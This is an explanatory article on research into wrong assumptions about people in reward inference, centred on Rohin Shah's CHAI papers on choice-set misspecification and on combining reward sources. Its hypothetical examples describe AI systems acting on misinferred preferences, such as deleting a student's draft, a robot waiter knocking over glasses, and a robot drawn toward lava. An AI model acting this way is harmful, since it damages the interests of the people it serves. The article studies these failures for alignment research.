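# Rohin Shah's papers with CHAI colleagues on wrong assumptions in reward inference

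## What is reward inference, and why are its assumptions about people always partly wrong?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do, say or choose. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world, or each course of action, a number for how good it is. An artificial agent can then look for the behaviour with the highest total. Every method of reward inference relies on a model of how a person's wants lead to their behaviour, and people are too complicated for any such model to be exactly right. Researchers call the mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the evidence *misspecification*.

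Rohin Shah co-authored two papers on this problem around the end of his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. They presented it at an AI safety workshop at the IJCAI 2020 conference and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2021, after Shah had moved to DeepMind. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied the case where two methods infer different rewards for the same person. Krasheninnikov and van Hoof were at the University of Amsterdam, though Krasheninnikov did the work at Berkeley, and the paper appeared on arXiv in March 2021.

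### Why infer rewards at all

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer usually writes the reward function by hand. But that function specifies the best behaviour in every possible situation, and, as Shah pointed out on the podcast TalkRL, no designer has checked every situation. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagined a robot waiter that earns a point for each dish it serves and loses value by being slow. The best policy for that robot may include behaviour the designer didn't want but forgot to rule out: tracking dirt over the furniture, knocking over glasses in its hurry, and splitting one dish into several smaller ones.

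One way around the problem is to infer the reward from evidence that people provide. A person can demonstrate the task, compare two attempts at it, correct the robot mid-motion, or give instructions. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot can also skip the reward and imitate the person's actions directly. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) compares the two approaches. Imitation needs no model of the person, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and works poorly when conditions change. Reward learning can generalise better, because it tries to capture why a behaviour is good, but it needs a model of the person.

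A wrong model of a person can lead a system to do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The right explanation is the planning fallacy, in which people commonly underestimate how long things take. A system that instead assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

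### From a choice to a belief

Bayesian reward inference starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each described by its weights θ, and gives each candidate a prior probability. Then the person makes a choice c. For each candidate, the system calculates how likely a person with that reward function would have been to make that choice. It multiplies this likelihood by the prior and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

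The model of the person enters at the likelihood. By far the most common model treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all c′ in C)

Here r is the reward function with weights θ, and C is the set of options the person chose from. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The sum in the denominator turns the scores into probabilities, and it makes a choice informative only in comparison with the other options.

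For example, suppose someone picks tea over coffee, and there are two equally likely candidate reward functions, one that gives tea 1 and coffee 0 and another that gives the reverse. With β = 1, a tea-lover picks tea 73 percent of the time and a coffee-lover 27 percent, so the posterior probability that the person prefers tea is 73 percent. With β = 3, it is 95 percent. If there was no coffee in the house, both would pick tea with probability 1, so the posterior stays at 50 percent however large β is.

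The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people's mistakes are random and average out over time, so it can go wrong when someone keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the person in our example wants coffee but keeps grabbing the tea because the tins look alike. After ten such mornings, with β still at 1, the system assigns a probability of more than 99.99 percent to the person preferring tea, and more data of the same kind raises that probability further.

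Irrationality harms reward inference when the system is wrong about how the person is irrational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behavior reveals nothing about which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a system that knows about the optimism learns more from the biased person than from the rational one.

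### Options on display and options in the mind

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this one formula covers most of the evidence researchers had used up to then. For each kind of feedback, the framework needs a choice set C and a *grounding function*, which maps each option in C to a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores what a robot does, so it cannot directly score a sentence or the press of a button.

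Pressing a robot's off switch maps to the trajectory in which the robot stops where it is and stays there, while leaving the switch alone maps to whatever the robot was about to do. A press therefore counts as a comparison between those two trajectories, and it lowers the estimated reward of the robot's plan. Language works in a similar way. "Do not go into the water" is literally consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that. The formula accounts for this by including the other possible instruction in the denominator.

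Some choice sets are explicit. When an experimenter shows someone two clips and asks which is better, everyone knows what the options were. Other choice sets are implicit. When a person gives a demonstration, the set is every demonstration they might have given, and nobody lists them. Implicit sets are attractive because the person searches through a huge number of possibilities. But Jeon and colleagues warned that the system cannot observe an implicit set and may get it wrong, which would make its inference worse. Freedman and colleagues based their paper on that warning.

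Even a hand-written reward function can serve as evidence about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name, in which the options are the reward functions a designer might have written, and each one maps to the behaviour it produces in the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior stays spread over positive and negative lava weights. A robot that plans for the worst of the plausible rewards then walks around the lava. It would also walk around an unexpected pot of gold, a drawback the paper acknowledges.

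Shah worked on two extensions of these ideas before the papers of 2020 and 2021. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced the designer's single choice with a series of small questions, in which the designer picks the best of a few reward functions. This brings out preferences between suboptimal behaviours. For instance, we can't tell from a designer's favourite flight whether, among the others, they prefer a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. With simulated designers, small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five rounds.

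The other extension, which led to the 2021 paper, began with *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). It inferred rewards from a single snapshot of a place where someone has been living. If a vase stands unbroken where a careless person would have knocked it over, the resident probably cares about it. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the resident would have taken, because its survival was then no evidence of care. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea from small grids to simulated robots. The inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually demands some change, so the two conflict. In the 2019 paper, Shah and his colleagues added them together with an adjustable weight, which they said could be improved upon.

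### Learning the model of the person

If any assumed bias will be wrong, an obvious response is to learn the biases from data along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They described a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a procedure that contains all the person's biases and turns a world and a reward into behaviour.

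Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the task is impossible without further assumptions, however much behaviour is observed. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. A person who perfectly pursues one reward also behaves identically to a person who perfectly sabotages the opposite reward.

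So the authors assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions to identify the planner. The first was that the rewards are already known for some tasks. They trained a neural network to learn the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then froze it and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second was that the person is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

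The people were also simulated, and moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One was optimal and five had biases: short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence, and two forms of giving in to nearby temptations or elaborately avoiding them. Each of the six also had a noisy version with Boltzmann randomness in its moves. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the paper's figures for each simulated person.

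| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network, learns biases from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Network, learns biases with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
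| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

The network in the fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. It learned a planner and a reward that together predicted behaviour better than any other network's, even though the reward was worthless. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves correctly on new maps, compared with 63.6 percent for the network with a near-optimal start.

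On average, learning the biases did roughly 7 to 10 points better than the Boltzmann assumption. But according to the paper's abstract, the loss from using a neural network as the planner dwarfs this benefit. When the person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward and the learned ones only about 87. The table only partly supports the abstract's conclusion. For the six people without noise, the exact planner did best every time, even though its assumption was false for five of them, because a biased person who reliably ends up at the best square still shows where that square is. For the noisy people, the exact planner did terribly and learning from known rewards did very well. The table doesn't include an exact planner that expects noise, which would have been the natural comparison for the noisy people.

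Shah discussed the paper in December 2020 with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that learning the biases "only helped a little bit", and only compared with other methods that also had to use the network. An exact Boltzmann model would have done better than the networked one. He now thought the Boltzmann model was fairly reasonable, since it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one, though he agreed that it would treat a systematic error as a preference. He had also dropped his original motive for the project, which was the belief that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and so had to be given the right one. By 2020 he was "not at all convinced that it will matter at all for AGI alignment", that is, for making artificial general intelligence do what people want.

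He still defended the broader idea of an AI system that tries to help people and infers their preferences as part of helping. Such a system would read, ask questions and check its plans with people, and much less than a fifth of what it learned would come from watching behaviour. It would therefore have many models of people, all imperfect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accepted that imperfection and looked for a way to combine rewards that tolerates it, while Freedman and colleagues tried to find which wrong assumptions do the most harm.

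## What happens when a robot is mistaken about which options a person had?

A shopper wants peanuts, and the supermarket sells two packets. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper and looks dull, but contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, likes paying more, and prefers fewer peanuts.

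Freedman and colleagues open their paper with this story. The shopper had noticed only one packet, so buying it was a good choice. The robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had turned down other packets. That error enters the Boltzmann formula through the choice set in the denominator.

The paper uses C_H for the set of options the person really chose from and C_R for the set the robot assumes the person chose from. C_R is separate from what the robot itself can do. For example, a robot arm may be able to move in ways its owner can't demonstrate, but this is a problem only if the robot assumes the owner could have demonstrated them.

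### Five classes of mistake

The paper sorts these mistakes by where the best option lies and how the two sets relate. The best option is the one with the highest true reward in either set. The class begins with A if both sets contain it, and with B if only the robot's set does, so that the person could not have chosen it. The number that follows indicates whether C_R is a subset of C_H (1), a superset (2), or only overlaps it (3). The table restates the classes using the supermarket example.

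| Class | Robot's set | Best option | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than the person's | In both sets | The shopper compared three packets, including the best. The robot thinks they compared the best and one other. |
| A2 | Larger than the person's | In both sets | The shopper compared the best packet and one other. The robot thinks they compared a third as well. |
| A3 | Overlaps the person's | In both sets | Both sets include the best packet, and each also has a packet that the other lacks. |
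| B2 | Larger than the person's | Only in the robot's set | The shopper missed the best packet. The robot thinks they saw it, along with everything they really saw. |
| B3 | Overlaps the person's | Only in the robot's set | The shopper missed the best packet. The robot thinks they saw it, and doesn't know about another packet that they did see. |

Class B1 cannot exist, because it would require the robot's set to lie entirely inside the person's set and also contain an option the person lacks.

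Freedman and colleagues also set aside every case in which the person chooses something outside C_R, because the robot then knows that its assumption was false and can fall back on a safe default behaviour. This excludes the case where only the person has the best option, since a person who chooses well would pick it and reveal the mistake. The five remaining classes are the mistakes that a single choice can't reveal for certain.

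### Paths through lava

The researchers simulated both the people and the robots on four 20-by-20 grids to measure the effect of each class of mistake. The robot starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. Squares can contain lava, in amounts from 0 to 1. The robot moves one square at a time, including diagonally, and an episode ends at the goal or after 35 steps. The true reward has weights for lava, for each step taken, and for the goal, which has a weight of 2.0. The robot starts with the correct weight for the goal and assigns equal probability to all candidate values of the other two.

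For each grid, the researchers listed every path that would be best under at least one candidate reward function. From this list they drew random pairs of sets, C_H and C_R, six per class on each grid, for 24 runs per class. The simulated person picked the path in C_H with the highest true reward, and that path was the only evidence in the run. The researchers discarded duplicates and pairs where C_R did not contain the person's choice.

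The robot interpreted that path twice, once using the correct set and once using C_R. For each of the two beliefs, it averaged the candidate weights according to their probabilities and computed the best route for the average. The main measure is regret:

regret = true reward of the route planned with the correct set − true reward of the route planned with C_R

Regret here compares the mistaken robot's belief with that of a robot that knows the correct set of options. The second robot may still be unsure what the person wants, and the mistaken robot may do better by luck, which makes regret negative. The other measure, entropy change, compares how spread out the probabilities are in the two beliefs. It is positive when the mistake makes the robot overconfident and negative when it makes it underconfident.

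| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every class. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that a wrong choice set often didn't shift the robot's belief enough to change its route. The effect on the robot's confidence was more consistent than the effect on its performance. The robot tended to be overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2.

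The mean regret for B3 (2.059) is nine times the mean for B2, but most of it comes from very few runs. The worst B3 run had a regret of 24.7, which is about twelve times what the goal is worth and half of the total of about 49 across all 24 runs. The standard deviation is so large that at least one other run must have had a regret above 11, and those two runs make up more than 70 percent of the total. The worst run in B2 had a regret of 1.6, and the worst in A3 had 1.2.

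With so few runs, the averages are weak evidence about how the classes rank. The B3 mean is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero and the B2 mean about 1.7, and researchers usually want at least two. The typical B3 error caused no loss, and the 2-point average comes from rare errors that caused very large losses. The stronger case against B3 is an argument about why those large losses happen, which doesn't depend on the number of runs.

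### A person who always ends at the goal

Random sets don't resemble anyone's actual blind spots, so the researchers built a fifth grid around a plausible one. People tend to take "goal" to mean the place where you stop, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal square. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed the person had considered every path that could be best under some reward function.

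The two sets differed by one path, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person never thought of it, so they demonstrated a long path that ran through lava and ended at the goal. The robot inferred that they had considered the lava-free path and rejected it. Its belief was badly wrong and underconfident, with an entropy change of −0.614, and the regret was 0.666, a third of the value of the goal. This is a single hand-built case, so it illustrates how such a mistake could arise but not how often one does.

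### Why some mistakes cost nothing on average

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other, with means of 0.04 and −0.04 and identical standard deviations. Freedman and colleagues explain this with a theorem that, under two conditions, the expected regret from a wrong choice set is zero.

The proof starts with two choice sets, X and Y, from which the person would make the same choice c. R(X, c) is the true reward the robot earns if it sees c, assumes the choice set is X, and acts on the resulting belief.

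1. Suppose the person has X and the robot assumes Y. The regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c).
2. Now swap the sets, so that the person has Y and the robot assumes X. The person still chooses c, so the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), which is the same number with the opposite sign.
3. If both arrangements are equally likely, the two regrets cancel. This holds for every pair of sets, so the average over all pairs is zero.

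An invented example, which is not from the paper, shows the cancellation. Each path has two numbers, the amount of lava on it and its length, and the person dislikes both equally. The true weights are (−1, −1), so the path (3, 4) has a reward of −7. The robot knows that each weight is either 1 or −1, considers the four combinations equally likely, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

Suppose the person can show (3, 4) or (4, 4), and shows (3, 4). A robot that knows these were the two options gives the truth a probability of 37 percent. It gives another 37 percent to "dislikes lava, likes length", because both paths have the same length, so the choice doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes length.

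Next, suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the person could also have shown (3, 5). This A2 mistake raises the probability of the truth from 37 to 47 percent. The person never rejected the longer path but would have if it had been available, so the robot learns something true from a comparison that never took place. In the reverse case, the person has all three paths but the robot assumes only two. The robot then gives the truth a probability of 37 percent instead of 47.

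A wrong choice set can help because the robot's model of the person is partly wrong even with the correct set. The simulated people always pick the best path, while the Boltzmann formula allows for occasional mistakes, and a second error can happen to offset this one. If the model were right in every other respect, a wrong choice set could never improve the robot's decisions on average over all the rewards the robot considers possible.

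Both of the theorem's conditions are demanding. One is that the person would choose the same thing from either set. If the person always picks the best option, this holds in the A classes, because both sets contain that option. It fails in every B case, where only the robot's set contains the best option and the person would therefore have chosen differently from it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the peanut shopper.

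The other condition is that swapping the person's actual set of options with the set the robot assumes gives an equally likely case. An engineer who always assumes that people can do anything the robot can do will make A2 mistakes and never A1 mistakes, so the errors won't cancel out. Zero expected regret applies to a balanced mixture of errors and doesn't show that either A1 or A2 is harmless by itself. Even in a balanced mixture, individual runs can go well or badly.

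The theorem also covers A3, although the paper applies it only to A1 and A2. Swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so random draws should average out near zero. The observed mean was −0.001, which is a modest independent check on the theorem. The perfect symmetry between A1 and A2 is not an independent check, because the researchers presumably used the same pairs of sets for both classes and swapped them. Independent random draws would almost never match to the last digit.

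### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

The inference goes most wrong when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. The robot assumes that people tend to choose well, so it looks for a reward function under which that option would be the best, and the functions that fit reverse what the person wants.

In the A classes this can't happen unless C_R has only one member, because the person has picked the best option there is. In B2 the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, so if the person had at least two options, it also includes one they rejected, which is worse than the one they chose. B3 doesn't guarantee this, because the robot may be unaware of the options the person rejected.

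Freedman and colleagues show this with a person who has two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. In a B2 mistake, the robot's set included both paths and several better ones. The robot worked out that the person disliked lava, but it also concluded that they liked long paths, because its set held shorter paths with the same amount of lava. In a B3 mistake, the set left out the path the person rejected, and the chosen path was the longest in the set and had the most lava. The robot concluded that the person wanted the path to be as long and have as much lava as possible.

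The invented example gives the same pattern in numbers. The person again has (3, 4) and (4, 4) and picks (3, 4). This time the robot assumes that the options were (3, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3), which is a B3 mistake. For each combination of weights, it calculates how likely the person was to pick (3, 4):

- Someone who likes lava and length would score the three paths 7, 3 and 5, and would pick (3, 4) 87 percent of the time.
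- Someone who dislikes both would score them −7, −3 and −5, and would pick (3, 4) only 1.6 percent of the time.
- For someone who likes one and dislikes the other, the three paths tie, so the probability is one third.

Dividing each of these by their total gives the last column below. The B2 column shows the results when the robot adds (4, 4), the path the person actually turned down.

| What the person might want | Correct set | B2 | B3 |
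|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes lava and length (the truth) | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| Dislikes lava, likes length | 37% | 40% | 22% |
| Likes lava, dislikes length | 13% | 23% | 22% |
| Likes lava and length (the opposite) | 13% | 35% | 56% |

With one bad path added to the robot's set, the exact opposite of the truth is no longer the likeliest explanation, but the truth still has a probability of only 2 percent. If the B2 robot acts on average weights, as the robots in the paper do, it would still be mildly attracted to lava, even though the likeliest single explanation is that the person dislikes it. The average weight on lava is +0.16 in the B2 case and +0.55 in the B3 case, compared with −0.46 for the correct set.

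The proviso that the person had at least two options also matters. The peanut shopper in the paper's opening story had only one packet to choose, while the robot assumed a choice between that packet and a better one. This is a B2 mistake, but the robot still learns the reverse of the truth on every count. A person with only one option in mind can therefore mislead the robot as badly in B2 as in B3.

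Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) suggest, based on these results, that robots should assume large choice sets, while Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for small ones.

### Random sets, toy grids and demonstrations

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic, and they planned to base later sets on real human biases. A later study, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), examines limited attention, the bias in the peanut story. It models drivers who plan their route using only the objects they attend to. A driver who habitually ignores ice drives straight over it, and a system that assumes full attention would have to explain this as something the driver wanted or as a random slip. The researchers simulated 1,000 such drivers and estimated their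 habits from 125 drives each. They estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars, because parked cars are so dangerous that drivers mostly attend to them whatever their habits. However, the method needs to know the drivers' rewards to estimate their attention, and the robot in the supermarket knows neither.

The grids were also very simple, and the authors wanted to test their classes in more realistic settings. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical version of the B classes. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick has to switch modes to control different axes, so the arm moves in slow, separate segments. The person can't demonstrate the best path, even though the robot could take it. The paper's method ignores the person's actions and rewards the robot for progress towards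 the end state, so the robot can find a quicker route. On a real arm, a pick-and-place task took 12 seconds with this method, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that imitated the demonstrations. The method works when the task is to reach a certain state, so it wouldn't have helped on the fifth grid, where the path the person overlooked didn't end at the goal.

The experiments covered only demonstrations, where the choice set is implicit. Developers often refine chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, so the options are explicit. Freedman still named wrong assumptions about the choice set among this method's weaknesses in a talk at Stanford, according to CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024).

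People can also overlook differences between the options they are shown. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split of votes can mean two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. In one constructed case, answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority gets every pair right. But people compare B and C closely and barely compare A and C, so B beats C by a wide margin while A beats C narrowly. The standard method then ranks B above A. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers, and found more circular preferences than chance would produce. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could differences in taste among voters.

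## Is it safer to assume that people had more options, or fewer?

A robot can rarely know exactly which options a person had, so its designers have to decide whether to risk assuming too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, class B3, which had by far the highest average regret, can't occur, and the fairly harmless class A2 becomes more likely. Jonnavittula and Losey instead recommend that a robot assume the person could have done little besides what they did.

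### Teaching a robot to carry coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey imagine someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints to coordinate, and the best this person can do is avoid tipping the cup over completely. If the robot assumes the person could have shown it any motion the arm can make, it concludes that they want to spill, because they passed up many motions that would have spilled less.

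Some invented numbers show how much depends on the assumed options. Suppose the person's best attempt spills 75 percent of the coffee. The robot initially considers it equally likely that they want to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. The fraction spilled counts as a loss in the first case and a gain in the second, and β is 2.

| Options the robot assumes (share spilled) | Probability of "wants it upright" after one demonstration | After ten identical demonstrations |
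|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent | 27% | less than 0.01% |
| 75 or 100 percent | 62% | 99.3% |
| 75 percent only | 50% | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove three propositions about a person who always picks the best option available. A candidate reward function then gets a likelihood of 1 if it ranks the demonstration above every other option in the robot's set, and 0 otherwise. Adding an option to the set can therefore rule out candidates but never bring one back.

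1. A robot that assumes too many options is overconfident compared with one that knows the real set, and a robot that assumes too few is underconfident. (The proof needs the candidates to start out equally likely, because ruling out a strong favourite could leave the robot less sure.)
2. At worst, assuming too many options makes the robot certain of the wrong reward.
3. At worst, assuming too few teaches the robot nothing. If its set contains only the demonstration, every reward function fits equally well.

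The robot can't rely on demonstrations to show the limits of people's options, because people who are trying to teach well rarely choose their worst ones. With one good option, one bad option and β = 5, the chance of seeing the bad option at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

Their method instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have produced. It adds random wobbles to the demonstration and looks for two similar motions, one that needs fewer joystick commands and one in which the commands change less. In the coffee example, these motions spill more than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

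They first tested this on simulated people with handicaps. One could see only nearby lava, for example, and another had to steer three race cars but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed every option was available were overconfident, while the new method correctly inferred what the simulated people wanted.

Ten students then taught a real robot arm to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker, and carry coffee, giving three to five demonstrations of each task. The new method estimated the true reward weights more accurately than assuming that people had every option or considering only random wobbles. It also produced better motions, and the students rated it higher.

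The test was one-sided, though, because the researchers gave the students a different handicap in each task to keep them from demonstrating the behaviour they wanted. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The study doesn't show how the method compares when people can demonstrate exactly what they want.

A robot can also allow for clumsy teachers without inferring a reward. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot that imitates people also considers actions close to the ones they took and looks for a simple policy that explains the overall trend. If someone hits a hockey puck off-centre, the robot considers nearby motions that would have hit it in the middle.

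### Which mistakes each assumption allows

If every option in the robot's set was also available to the person, the mistake can't be in class B. If the person chose the best option they had, the mistake is A1, and that option is also the best in any smaller set that includes it. The robot may learn too little, but the person's true preferences still fit the evidence.

Suppose the robot assumes the person had more options than they did. If the person could still do what they wanted (A2), they would have rejected the extra options anyway, and assuming them can help. If they couldn't (B2), the robot treats the best option as one they turned down. Assuming more options is therefore fairly safe when the person at the controls is an expert, but risky when they are a beginner.

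The two papers also differ in what they compare large sets with. Freedman and colleagues compare them with sets that leave out some of the person's options and include others the person lacked. Going from B3 to B2 does help there, since average regret was much lower in B2. Jonnavittula and Losey compare large sets with sets that contain only things the person could do, which rules out class B.

A robot can't be sure of building such a set. A random wobble might hold the cup straighter than the person ever could, and the robot would then count it as an option the person rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that the method has settings that may need tuning for each environment. A robot can also be so cautious that it learns nothing from a choice, as when it assumes the peanut shopper saw only one packet.

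### A disagreement about confidence

The two papers contradict each other on which mistake makes a robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues find overconfidence when the robot assumes too few options (A1), with a mean entropy change of +0.256, compared with −0.256 when it assumes too many (A2). They define the change as the entropy of the belief from the correct set of options minus the entropy of the belief from the robot's set, so a positive number means overconfidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse for a perfectly rational person, and they find the same reversal in simulations of people who make mistakes.

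In the earlier example of tea and coffee, if there was no coffee in the house, choosing tea is no evidence of a preference, so the robot's belief should stay at 50/50. A robot that wrongly assumes there was coffee moves to 88/12 when β = 2. If the person does prefer tea, this is an A2 mistake, and it makes the robot more confident. The entropy change, as Freedman and colleagues define it, is +0.33, whereas their average for A2 is negative.

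The same logic applies to longer menus. Beidi Hu pointed out in an interview with the business school Chicago Booth that choosing chocolate from ten ice cream flavours suggests a stronger preference than choosing it from two.

An extra option can reduce confidence. If the first comparison pointed towards the wrong reward, a second pointing towards the right one would bring the belief back towards 50/50. But something like this would have to happen in most runs to explain the published figures, because at least three quarters of the A2 runs had an entropy change below −0.11. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the average change is more than five standard errors from zero.

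The paper's own regret figures fit Jonnavittula and Losey's account better. Freedman and colleagues explain that regret can be negative when a mistake makes the robot more confident in the true reward, and the mean regret for A2 was slightly negative. This is weak support, because a difference that small could easily be chance.

Someone may have subtracted the two entropies in the wrong order, which would explain the negative figures in A2, in B2 and on the fifth grid, where the robot also assumed too many options. Swapping the labels A1 and A2 would not explain B2 or the fifth grid. The regret table for A1 and A2 contains a different error, because it lists a first quartile higher than the third for both classes, which is impossible. But none of this proves that the entropy signs are wrong. The 2020 workshop version by Freedman and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it has the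 same definition, numbers and signs.

Whether the published sign is right matters for safety, even though it wouldn't change the regret figures. The robot on the fifth grid was wrong either way. It was also overconfident if the sign is reversed, but if the published sign is right, it was unsure and might have hesitated or asked for help.

### How accurate does a model of a person need to be?

A model of a person can be wrong about more than the choice set. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in any part of the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the person often does things to which the model assigns a low probability.

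Their first result is that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any error size, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that amount and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the maximum possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for sudden jumps in probability at the actions in the data. The researchers consider such a person unlikely to exist.

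Their second result rules out these jumps and gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually gets into. The guarantee requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward weights, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the weights change. The constant c measures how strongly it curves. Hong and colleagues offer the intuition that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch their preference to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation task where the condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

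The researchers tested how errors in the assumed model of a person affect the inferred reward, using small grids and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated people were short-sighted, misunderstood how their actions affected the world, or were still learning the game. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also trained a network to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This result is encouraging, but real attempts to improve a model of people may not move so directly towards an accurate one.

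In the coffee example, the KL divergence also depends on what the person can do. Suppose the robot assumes all five outcomes are possible and the person wants the cup upright, with β still at 2. If the person can only spill 75 or 100 percent, the divergence is 1.87. If they can only spill 0 or 25 percent, it's 0.37. The same assumption is much further from the truth about the clumsy person. The divergence is infinite if the model rules out something the person sometimes does, so the bound offers no guarantee when the robot assumes too few options.

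Other simulations, in *Human irrationality*, give more reason for caution. A robot that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored the evidence and kept its prior. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise. In Jonnavittula and Losey's analysis, a robot that assumes a small choice set learns nothing at worst, which would be an improvement in cases where assuming noise does worse than keeping the prior.

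### Asking about feedback that doesn't fit

A robot doesn't have to settle for one assumption if it can notice signs that the assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggested, as future work, that robots identify unrealistic combinations of feedback and choice set and check them with the person. A person's behaviour can also contain clues that an assumption is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives by someone with limited attention, then assumed full attention and searched for the rewards, randomness and short-sightedness that best explained the drives. Even the best fit couldn't capture how the driver behaved.

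In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that looks for inconsistency in a person's demonstrations. If the person carries a cup upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which someone did or didn't try to control that feature. It uses a language model to discard irrelevant features, then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations.

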